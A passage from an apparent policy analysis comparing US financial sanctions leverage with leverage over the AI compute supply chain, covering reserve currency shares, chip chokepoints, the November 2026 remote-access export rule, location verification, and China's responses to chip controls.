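| Central banks' currency reserves, mid-2026 | 56.7% | About 2% |
| Foreign exchange trades, April 2025 (shares add up to 200%) | 89% | 8.5% |
| Value of payments over SWIFT | About half | 2.9% |

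The dollar made up about 71% of central bank reserves in 1999. In the second quarter of 2026, its share slipped from 57.18% to 56.70%, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The euro's share rose to 20.6%, its highest since 2014, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026). The dollar's share of foreign exchange trading, by contrast, has stayed between about 85% and 90% in every survey by the Bank for International Settlements since 2001.

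These measures can diverge because they cover different activities. Reserves are a form of saving, and a central bank can hold more euros without changing how its country's importers pay their bills. Currency traders mostly want a market where they can deal quickly and cheaply. Someone converting Korean won into Mexican pesos usually buys dollars first, because far more people trade each currency against the dollar than against the other. The SWIFT figures leave out payments whose messages are sent through other systems. If a Russian bank moves its payments to SPFS, they drop out of the total, and the dollar's share may rise.

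CIPS handled 175 trillion yuan in 2024, up 43% in a year, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Its daily average reached a record 920.5 billion yuan (about $134 billion) in March 2026, then fell to 674 billion, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). That 674 billion was no higher than the daily average for 2024, which works out at about 700 billion yuan per working day. Even in the record month, CIPS handled only about 6% as much as CHIPS. Much of the growth reflects China's own trade. CGTN puts the yuan's share of settlement in goods trade at 28.1% in the first half of 2025.

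American leverage over a foreign bank comes mainly from the bank's need to clear dollars. Foreign exchange trading is probably the best guide to that need among the three measures in the table, though much of it is financial and has little to do with imports and exports. The reserve share matters more for the threat of a freeze on a central bank's assets. Even then, the location of the assets can matter more than the currency. Russia had moved reserves from dollars into euros before 2022, but the allies froze both.

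Official reserves also leave out a lot of dollars that governments control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra note that China's banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank holds. Dollars make up about 70% of the state commercial banks' foreign-currency assets abroad, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the latest year disclosed. China has therefore moved many of its dollars to other institutions rather than giving them up. State banks that lend and borrow in dollars also need correspondent banks, so this shift has done little to protect China from exclusion from the dollar system.

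### What moved central banks out of dollars

Exchange rates alone can change the dollar's share of reserves. A central bank that holds $60 billion and €40 billion when a euro is worth a dollar has 60% of its reserves in dollars. If the dollar then loses 10% of its value against the euro, the euros are worth $44.4 billion and the dollar's share falls to 57.5%, although the bank has sold nothing. In the second quarter of 2025, the dollar fell 7.9% against the euro, and its reported share of global reserves dropped from 57.79% to 56.32%. The IMF's *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) attributed nearly all of that drop to exchange rates.

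In *The Stealth Erosion of Dollar Dominance* (2022), Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found that central banks had moved reserves out of dollars since 1999, even after they adjusted the figures for exchange rates and interest rates. About a quarter of the shift went into yuan. The rest went into the currencies of smaller economies, such as Australia, Canada, South Korea and Sweden. A government that feared sanctions would have little reason to choose those currencies, since their issuers are American allies or partners. Most of the shift probably had more to do with better returns and easier trading in the smaller currencies.

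The same three economists found stronger signs of a sanctions effect in gold. In *Gold as International Reserves* (2023), they compared countries over several decades and found that gold's share of a country's reserves rose when the United States, Britain, the EU or Japan imposed financial sanctions on it. There was some evidence that the share rose more when these governments imposed sanctions together, which makes sense because a country facing only American sanctions can still move into euros or yen. The 14 countries that had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least five percentage points were all emerging markets. The link between sanctions and gold is an association, and governments under sanctions often have other reasons to want gold, such as a war or a financial crisis.

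In 2024, Linda Goldberg and Oliver Hannaoui of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that 31 of the 55 countries for which they had estimates raised the dollar's share of their reserves between 2015 and 2021, even though the global share fell. A few large holders, including Russia, accounted for most of the global decline.

All three studies rely mainly on data from before the freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022. If the freeze had frightened central banks generally, the dollar's share of reserves should have started falling faster. It fell by about half a percentage point a year between 1999 and 2021, and has fallen at about the same rate since. These figures exclude gold, however, which central banks have bought in large amounts since 2022.

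*For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reports on an OMFIF survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds, in which more planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them. *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (La Tribune, 2026) reports that 5% of reserve managers were considering adding dollars, 16% euros and 32% gold. La Tribune links the change to protectionism and unstable policymaking as well as geopolitical tension, so sanctions are only one likely cause. Stated plans are also weaker evidence of diversification than actual purchases.

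### A bypass for one target

The political scientist Carla Norrlof predicted in Project Syndicate in March 2025 that the dependencies states exploit in this way will eventually collapse. *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* predicts, less drastically, that many small adaptations will gradually leave less of the world's traffic open to American monitoring and restriction. The global figures give little support to the prediction of collapse and are consistent with slow erosion, but most of the movement away from the dollar system that researchers can connect to sanctions has come from countries that were already sanctioned or had reason to expect sanctions.

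Russia moved away from the dollar fastest. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found from customs records that the yuan's share of Russian import payments rose from about 3% in 2021 to 20% by the end of 2022.

Russia's entire trade with China in 2024 was worth roughly a ninth of what CHIPS handles in a single day, so moving all of it out of dollars, as the two countries largely have, would not visibly change the dollar's worldwide share. But the shift matters a great deal to American leverage over Russia, because China supplies many of the goods that Russia can no longer buy in the West. Clayton and colleagues' model also implies that the first alternative to a hub weakens its power the most.

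Iran's bypass is smaller still and works much like INSTEX. In October 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese buyer of Iranian oil deposited payments with a little-known financial company called Chuxin, which used the money to pay Chinese contractors building infrastructure in Iran. As much as $8.4 billion moved through this arrangement in 2024, whereas INSTEX handled about €500,000 in total.

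The Chinese channel had two advantages. China buys a great deal of Iranian oil, so there was plenty of money on the Chinese side to pay exporters and contractors. Many of the companies that trade with Iran also do little business in the United States, so they have less to fear from secondary sanctions than a large European bank does. A government that wants to bypass the dollar system therefore needs firms that can do without the American market, and European governments had trouble finding them.

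This kind of bypass keeps essential trade going, but it makes the target dependent on whoever runs it. Iran has had to sell its oil to China at a discount and spend much of the proceeds on Chinese goods and construction. The bypass also offers no protection against physical force, and since July 2026 the American naval blockade has threatened Iran's oil shipments.

The United States has therefore lost more leverage over Russia and Iran than over countries that still do most of their business in dollars. The UAE reacted quickly to the American proposal against Banque Misr even though the dollar's share of reserves was near its lowest in decades. The larger danger for Washington is that the next target could use existing Chinese payment channels, provided it had enough to sell to China and banks that could manage without dollars. CIPS already has participants in 124 countries and regions, and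 Chinese firms have years of practice handling payments for countries under sanctions.

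## Which parts of the AI compute supply chain work like payment hubs

Two countries can stop paying each other in dollars by agreeing on another currency, as Russia and China largely have. But they can't get an advanced AI chip by agreement unless one of them can make it. Chips already delivered keep working after supplies are cut off, whereas a bank that loses its only dollar correspondent can't make any more dollar payments. Compute is therefore harder to replace than a payment channel but slower to take away, though some layers of the supply chain work more like payments than others.

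### The layers compared

Akimitsu compiled the market shares in this table. The times are rough judgements that assume a well-funded buyer who gets no help from existing suppliers. The last column shows how many governments would have to cooperate to close off most of the layer.

| Layer | Market share | Time to substitute | Whose law reaches it | States that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | A decade or more | The Netherlands; the United States through American parts | 1 or 2 |
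| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, 92% (older figure) | 4–5 years for an established maker, longer for a newcomer | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Up to 3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57%; top three, 100% | Several years | South Korea and the United States | 2 |
| Design software | Top three, 74% | Several years | The United States | 1 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, about 86% | Months to adapt software, years to match the supply | The United States | 1 |
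| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% | Weeks to months | The provider's home state and the data centre's host state | 1 for the top three, many for the rest |

Past cases suggest how long it could take to replace parts of the supply chain. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, and chips made with the technology reached mass production about twelve years later. TSMC already knew how to run a leading-edge plant, but its first Arizona plant, announced in May 2020, didn't begin volume production until late 2024. Samsung was already one of the three memory makers, yet it reportedly took about 18 months to get one generation of its memory approved for Nvidia's processors. Huawei lost access to American design software in 2019. Four years later it said that it and its partners had replacements, but only for chips several generations behind the best.

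Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. That number is about seven for cloud services, five for design software, 2.4 for memory and one for lithography. But for a government that wants to cut someone off, the number of jurisdictions matters more than the number of firms. The US government, for example, can give orders to all three main suppliers of design software.

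The foreign direct product rule reduces the number of states further, at least on paper. Since December 2024, the United States has used it to claim authority over high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea. But American officials can't inspect a Korean or Taiwanese factory without local cooperation, and it is the Dutch government that, under American pressure, has refused since 2019 to license ASML's most advanced lithography machines for China. For the previous generation of machines, the United States had to bring in Japan as well, because Nikon and Canon also make them.

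Most of these inputs make up a small share of the final product's cost, and Akimitsu shows that a higher price then does little harm. If an input makes up 2% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds only about 2% to the total, but if nobody will supply the input, the chip can't be made. In the cost formula for payments, an excluded buyer could carry on with worse suppliers, but a buyer excluded from a layer with only one supplier has no alternative.

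Lithography is the strongest chokepoint in the table by market share and time to substitute. It is also the furthest removed from AI users. A ban on new lithography machines would affect a laboratory that rents its chips only after it had reduced the chip supply, which could take years.

### What a cut-off does after one year and after three

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and doubles its stock every year, entirely through imports. Then its suppliers cut it off. For simplicity, all the chips are equally good.

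| Time since the cut-off | Former path | Stock if no chips fail | Stock if 10% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 200,000 | 100,000 (50%) | 90,000 (45%) |
| Three years | 800,000 | 100,000 (12.5%) | 73,000 (9%) |

After one month, the country still has 94% of the compute it would have had. After three years, it has an eighth. Nearly all of the loss comes from the chips that never arrived, though failures among its existing chips can add to it.

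The country's computing work falls more slowly than its stock. Over the first year it can do 69% of the work it would otherwise have done, and over three years about 30%. A laboratory that plans its research around a total amount of computing can make up some of the early shortfall by running a job for longer.

If the stock had been growing by 20% a year instead of doubling, the country would still have 58% of its expected compute after three years. The threat is therefore strongest against a country that is building up rapidly, and it would weaken if the build-up slowed for other reasons. Partial substitutes would also weaken it. If the stock had been doubling and the country could replace a fifth of its lost imports each year, it would have 30% of its expected compute after three years instead of 12.5%.

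Real chips are more complicated than the example. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that AI processors lose value quickly because more efficient generations replace them. An old chip may still run but use too much electricity per task for its owner to compete with anyone who has new ones. But better algorithms let the same chips do more, and export controls don't stop algorithms from improving.

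Such a slow effect suits denial better than coercion. A state that only wants to weaken a rival can wait three years for the gap to open, but one that wants a concession has to persuade the target now that it will suffer later, and the target may hope to find another supplier first. Iran accepted an interim nuclear agreement 20 months after its banks lost access to SWIFT. After the same period, the country in the example would still have all its original chips and almost a third of the compute it had expected.

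Two upstream layers work a little more like payments. Chip designers usually license their design software for a fixed term and need updates to use a new manufacturing process, so a supplier can stop serving them without taking anything back. The United States restricted sales of this software to China for about five weeks in mid-2025. Buyers of lithography machines also depend on the maker after delivery, for spare parts and visits from its engineers. ASML earned almost a quarter of its 2024 revenue from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold.

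### What keeps users from leaving

Banks stay with SWIFT mainly because other banks use it. Russia found it easier to copy the messaging technology than to get foreign banks to join its own system.

A rival chipmaker's main obstacle is learning to make the chips. Unlike a new payment hub, it doesn't need its customers to move together, because a laboratory can use a processor that no one else has, provided it works. Chipmakers improve their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, by making many wafers and tracing what went wrong. A newcomer has fewer wafers to learn from and sells fewer good chips from each, so it has less money for the next attempt.

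Capital is another barrier. A leading-edge plant can cost $20 billion, and a single extreme ultraviolet machine costs around $200 million. A rich state can pay for a plant, but gaining experience takes longer, and it can't buy a machine if the only maker refuses to sell.

Software gives chips something closer to a network effect. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a programming system that works only with its own processors. Programmers learned it because the chips were good, then wrote tools that made the chips more useful to other programmers. A laboratory that switches to another company's chips has to adapt its code and find new bugs, and it may get less performance from the new hardware for a while. Marciniak notes that European competition authorities have identified similar switching costs among cloud providers.

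These differences affect how leverage is likely to erode. When some members leave a payment system, they can cause others to leave, as in Clayton and colleagues' model. When a customer stops buying Nvidia's chips, the chips work just as well for everyone else, though Nvidia loses some revenue for research and, eventually, some programmers. Leverage should therefore erode more gradually in hardware, and the erosion should depend more on the quality of rival products than on how many customers have already switched. A single large country may also find it easier to replace Nvidia's chips than to replace a payment system. China has enough laboratories to support its own chipmakers even if no foreigner buys from them, but a payment system with only Chinese members can't be used to pay anyone abroad.

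### Whether supply chains make a weaker weapon than finance

Chips may be harder to weaponize than dollars. One reason is Drezner's point that a pipeline customer can look for another supplier. Another is that a cut-off takes effect slowly. Goods are also harder to track than payments. Banks record every transfer, but a seller may know nothing about a chip after it leaves the warehouse. Finally, the controlling state's companies lose sales. China brought Nvidia about $17 billion in revenue in the year to January 2025, while SWIFT lost very little by disconnecting some Iranian banks.

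But Drezner's customer can leave only if it has an alternative. Russia and China could give up the dollar quickly because they already had currencies and banks, while a newcomer to lithography would need much longer. Lost revenue is also less of an obstacle for sellers when other buyers are waiting for the same chips, as they often have been during the AI boom, though sellers can't count on that lasting.

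Each argument is right about a different period. Over the first few months, exclusion from dollar payments does far more damage than a chip cutoff. Over five years, a country may find it easier to work around the dollar than around ASML. A state that wants quick results from its control over compute therefore has to act on the chips already abroad, or keep chips from leaving in the first place.

### Rented chips

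A company that rents chips depends on their owner every day. If the owner closes the account, the work stops at once, much as a payment does when a correspondent bank refuses it. Something like this happened to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. In July 2025, days after the EU sanctioned Nayara, Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other cloud services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Indian law didn't require the suspension, so it looks like banks' earlier over-compliance with sanctions on Iran.

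But cloud services are the least concentrated layer in the table. A customer who loses Amazon can go to dozens of smaller companies, some outside American jurisdiction. AI chips have a dominant supplier under American law, but buyers don't depend on it from day to day. A government that could use its authority over chips to decide whom the cloud companies serve would combine the concentration of the chip market with the daily dependence of cloud customers.

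In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded that its rules didn't cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American export controls therefore didn't stop a data centre from giving a foreign customer remote access to chips that the customer couldn't have imported without a licence.

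### The remote-access rule of November 2026

That changed on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury also runs America's financial sanctions, which may be why the rule puts similar pressure on foreign intermediaries.

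The rule applies to advanced chips supplied to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. For example, if a data centre in Japan orders chips and plans to rent a large block of them to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company, a supplier that knows about the plan needs an American licence. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

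The Japanese operator may also need a licence. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires one if the chips arrive for other customers and the operator later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server doesn't remove them from the rule, because the usual exemption for products with little American content doesn't apply.

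Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which means they keep their existing chips but may not get the next generation. A bank in Dubai that handles Iranian payments faces a similar threat. Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, so some operators may have to defend those too.

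The bureau will decide applications case by case, so it can grant access with conditions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. It also requires licences for chips going to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several that work as one. A chip's rating is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to Nvidia's published figures, the H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, not counting a shortcut that works only on some data. Its rating is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so 758 H200s exceed the threshold.

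AMD's MI325X is rated at about 20,900, so 574 are enough to reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 36,000, so it takes 334, or 42 of the usual eight-chip servers. As a check, a January 2026 rule from the bureau gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips rated below 21,000, which means it would take more than 571 of either.

These numbers are small by industry standards. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips was more than 25 times as large as one with 758 H200s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 758 H200s would need about four years to do the computing that Meta reported for training the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. The threshold is therefore well below what a leading laboratory needs for training, but it still leaves room for smaller research projects and many ordinary business uses. It is also low enough that the rule covers many customers.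 By the ratio in Amazon's example, 758 chips draw only about a megawatt, so a government would have trouble spotting such a customer from outside and has to rely on what the data centre's operator knows.

Nvidia had started to limit this business before the rule appeared. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. The reaction after the rule was much larger. By early December, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026). Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

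All this happened more than two months before the deadline, which resembles how banks react to a threat from the Treasury. Some of it was probably a response to the new licences for the five countries, so not all of it is evidence about remote access. The rule may also change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would put control over remote access into export law itself.

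### Checking where a chip is

Remote access gives a government leverage over chips that customers use in someone else's data centre. Location verification would give it some information about where customer-owned chips are. In the most common design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the exchange to work out how far away the chip could be.

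Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow answer is less informative, since the chip may be far away or the connection may just be bad.

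The technology for this partly exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays, and that it would come first to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Customers can choose whether to install it. Nvidia described it as a tool that can monitor a fleet of chips but not control them.

American lawmakers have wanted to make such checks compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on advanced chips within six months of becoming law, and required sellers to tell the government if a chip turned up in the wrong place. By contrast, the changes Morrison Foerster lists for the remote-access rule include licences and checks on customers, but no duty to build anything into the chip.

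Location verification gives a government indirect leverage over chip buyers. It doesn't stop a chip from working, but a government that learns where a company's chips have gone can refuse to license the next shipment. It is therefore most useful against a buyer who expects to keep buying.

### Switching off a chip after sale

Remote disablement would remove the main difference between a chip and a payment. Some makers of other machines can already do this. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and some of it travelled as far as Chechnya before the thieves found that it had been locked remotely. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

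Researchers have proposed that AI chips run on expiring licences. The issuer would sign each licence with its key and set it to expire after a certain period or amount of computing. The chip would then slow down or stop until it received a new one. The issuer could restrict a hostile data centre by not renewing its licences, without having to send it a signal. Buyers would therefore need the issuer's approval repeatedly, as banks need a payment hub's.

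Modern processors already contain some of the parts, such as circuits that block software without the maker's signature. Securing the whole system against an owner who has physical access to the chip is harder, and nobody has publicly shown that it works at scale. Nvidia opposes the idea. In August 2025, soon after Chinese regulators questioned the company about suspected hidden controls in its chips, its chief security officer wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any. On this issue, the Chip Security Act as introduced called only for the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function.

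Even a working system would give little leverage at first, because it would cover only new chips and older ones would keep running. In the earlier example, if every chip delivered from now on had the feature, the controlling state could switch off half of the country's stock after one year and seven-eighths after three. Since the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, most of the chips it could switch off would belong to friendlier countries, which would want safeguards before buying any.

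### What the controls let a government see

SWIFT's messages gave the Treasury names, dates and amounts for individual payments. The remote-access rule will give the Commerce Department much less detail. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have to check who their customers are, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Most of this information stays with the companies unless someone applies for a licence or the government investigates.

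The rule's regular reporting mostly covers American companies. Stan explains that firms headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five higher-risk countries without a licence, but only if the US government gets monthly reports. The government may therefore have better records of Microsoft's chips in Malaysia than of chips a Chinese customer rents in a country outside those five, at least until that customer's use passes the threshold and someone applies for a licence.

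Neither ownership records nor location checks show what a chip is computing. The January 2026 rule requires some buyers to have procedures against unauthorised remote access, but these also concern who is using the chips. The exemption for recommender systems is harder to apply with only this information, because training a shop's recommender and training a language model can involve the same chips and similar amounts of electricity. An operator has to know what its customer is doing to claim the exemption honestly, and a customer with trade secrets may not want to disclose that.

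## How China evaded, replaced and refused American chips

The United States has aimed most of its compute controls at China. Chinese firms have smuggled and rented American chips, replaced some of them with their own, and learned to train models with less compute. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell. American decisions going back to 2018 help explain each response.

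### From ZTE to the H200

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had sold American technology to Iran and then misled officials about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE depended on American chips, and within four weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to replace its board, pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, and the department lifted the ban in July. The ban worked as coercion, partly because ZTE could meet the demands without any change in Chinese policy. But it also alarmed Beijing. That spring *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, began a series on 35 technologies whose foreign suppliers could cut China off.

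The United States put Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips until 2020, when the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to cover them. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. Washington never told Huawei what it could do to get off the list, so the listing was closer to denial than coercion. Huawei responded by helping to build a Chinese supply chain. In August 2023 it released a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

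From October 2022 the controls covered the whole country.

| Date | American decision | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips | Firms buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to fit the rules |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 too | Firms buy the much slower H20, and smuggling grows |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Firms use stockpiles and develop their own |
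| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Smuggling grows further |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 again | Regulators question Nvidia, and officials discourage purchases |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of the faster H200 | Beijing limits imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access | Too early to judge |

Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to fall just inside the limits. The H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s in the year before the United States restricted them.

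### Smuggling and rented chips

Evasion here means using chips that the controls were supposed to keep from China. It includes smuggling, which breaks American law, and renting chips abroad, which was mostly legal until the remote-access rule.

To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts often convert them to H100 equivalents. They divide each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. This measure ignores differences in memory and software. ChinaTalk used it to estimate the compute available to Chinese firms.

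| Source | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, gives almost the same total. Its author warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

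Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because Epoch assumes that journalists and officials have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. The two smuggling estimates both build on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

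The known cases of diversion add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not settled most of the allegations, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China. Because there are so few large cases, one investigation can change the totals a good deal. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges.

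Enforcement has been slow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after a scandal had drawn attention to the case. Chips sold under licence can also reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records indicating that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026.

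If ChinaTalk's central figures are right, rented chips added 56% to the compute inside China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggests that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute. Both figures are uncertain because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

Chinese labs seem able to train large models on chips rented abroad, although ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take time to travel from China. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and a developer in Beijing can easily wait a fraction of a second for an update. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The remote-access rule therefore threatens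 some of the compute that matters most to Chinese labs.

### Chinese chips in 2026

Substitution means using Chinese chips where a firm would otherwise have used American ones. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of them, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, and Cambricon, a specialist AI chipmaker, had 5%.

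DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* gives a lower count. It forecasts 2.12 million Chinese accelerators for 2026, up 136% from 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. That is little more than half of IDC's figure, probably because DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips for cloud data centres.

Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's. Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and considers Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei claims that its Atlas 350 card has nearly three times the performance of Nvidia's H20, according to Tom's Hardware. Both can be true, because the H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, so a card three times as fast as an H20 would still be less than half as fast as an H200.

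Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a Huawei system built from Ascend 910C chips needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing. Rhodium expects China to have enough electricity that this won't limit it at home, though the higher energy use makes the systems harder to sell in countries short of power.

Manufacturing is a tighter limit. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to expose the finest layers several times with older ones, which is slower and ruins more chips. Its advanced production is mostly at 7 nanometres. These numbers are labels for generations of chipmaking, and smaller ones mean denser circuits. TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their advanced capacity to 2 nanometres and below. Rhodium estimates that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what SMIC and Huawei have at 7.

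Huawei and SMIC don't publish their yields, the share of chips they make that work. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI processors was close to 40%, about double the figure a year earlier, and DIGITIMES still lists low yields as a constraint in 2026. Huawei's past sales also overstate what SMIC could produce, because some of Huawei's processors came from Taiwan. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made part in one of them.

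Memory may now be a bigger problem for Chinese chipmakers than processor output. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei could make millions of processor dies a month with 20,000 of them. But each die needs high-bandwidth memory, which only the three foreign firms make in large volumes. Huawei announced its own high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory, is trying to catch up. In September 2026, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%. The shortage would probably not have raised prices this fast if domestic memory were plentiful.

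Hudson cites a forecast that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1–2% of American production. That may be too low. If a B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, the forecast comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100 equivalents for the year. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in six months. By ChinaTalk's ratios, those were equivalent to about 190,000 H100s if they were all the older 910B and 440,000 if they were all the 910C. Some may have come from stock rather than new production. But even if Huawei kept up the higher rate all year, it would produce only about 5% of the computing power forecast for American production.

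### DeepSeek and training with less compute

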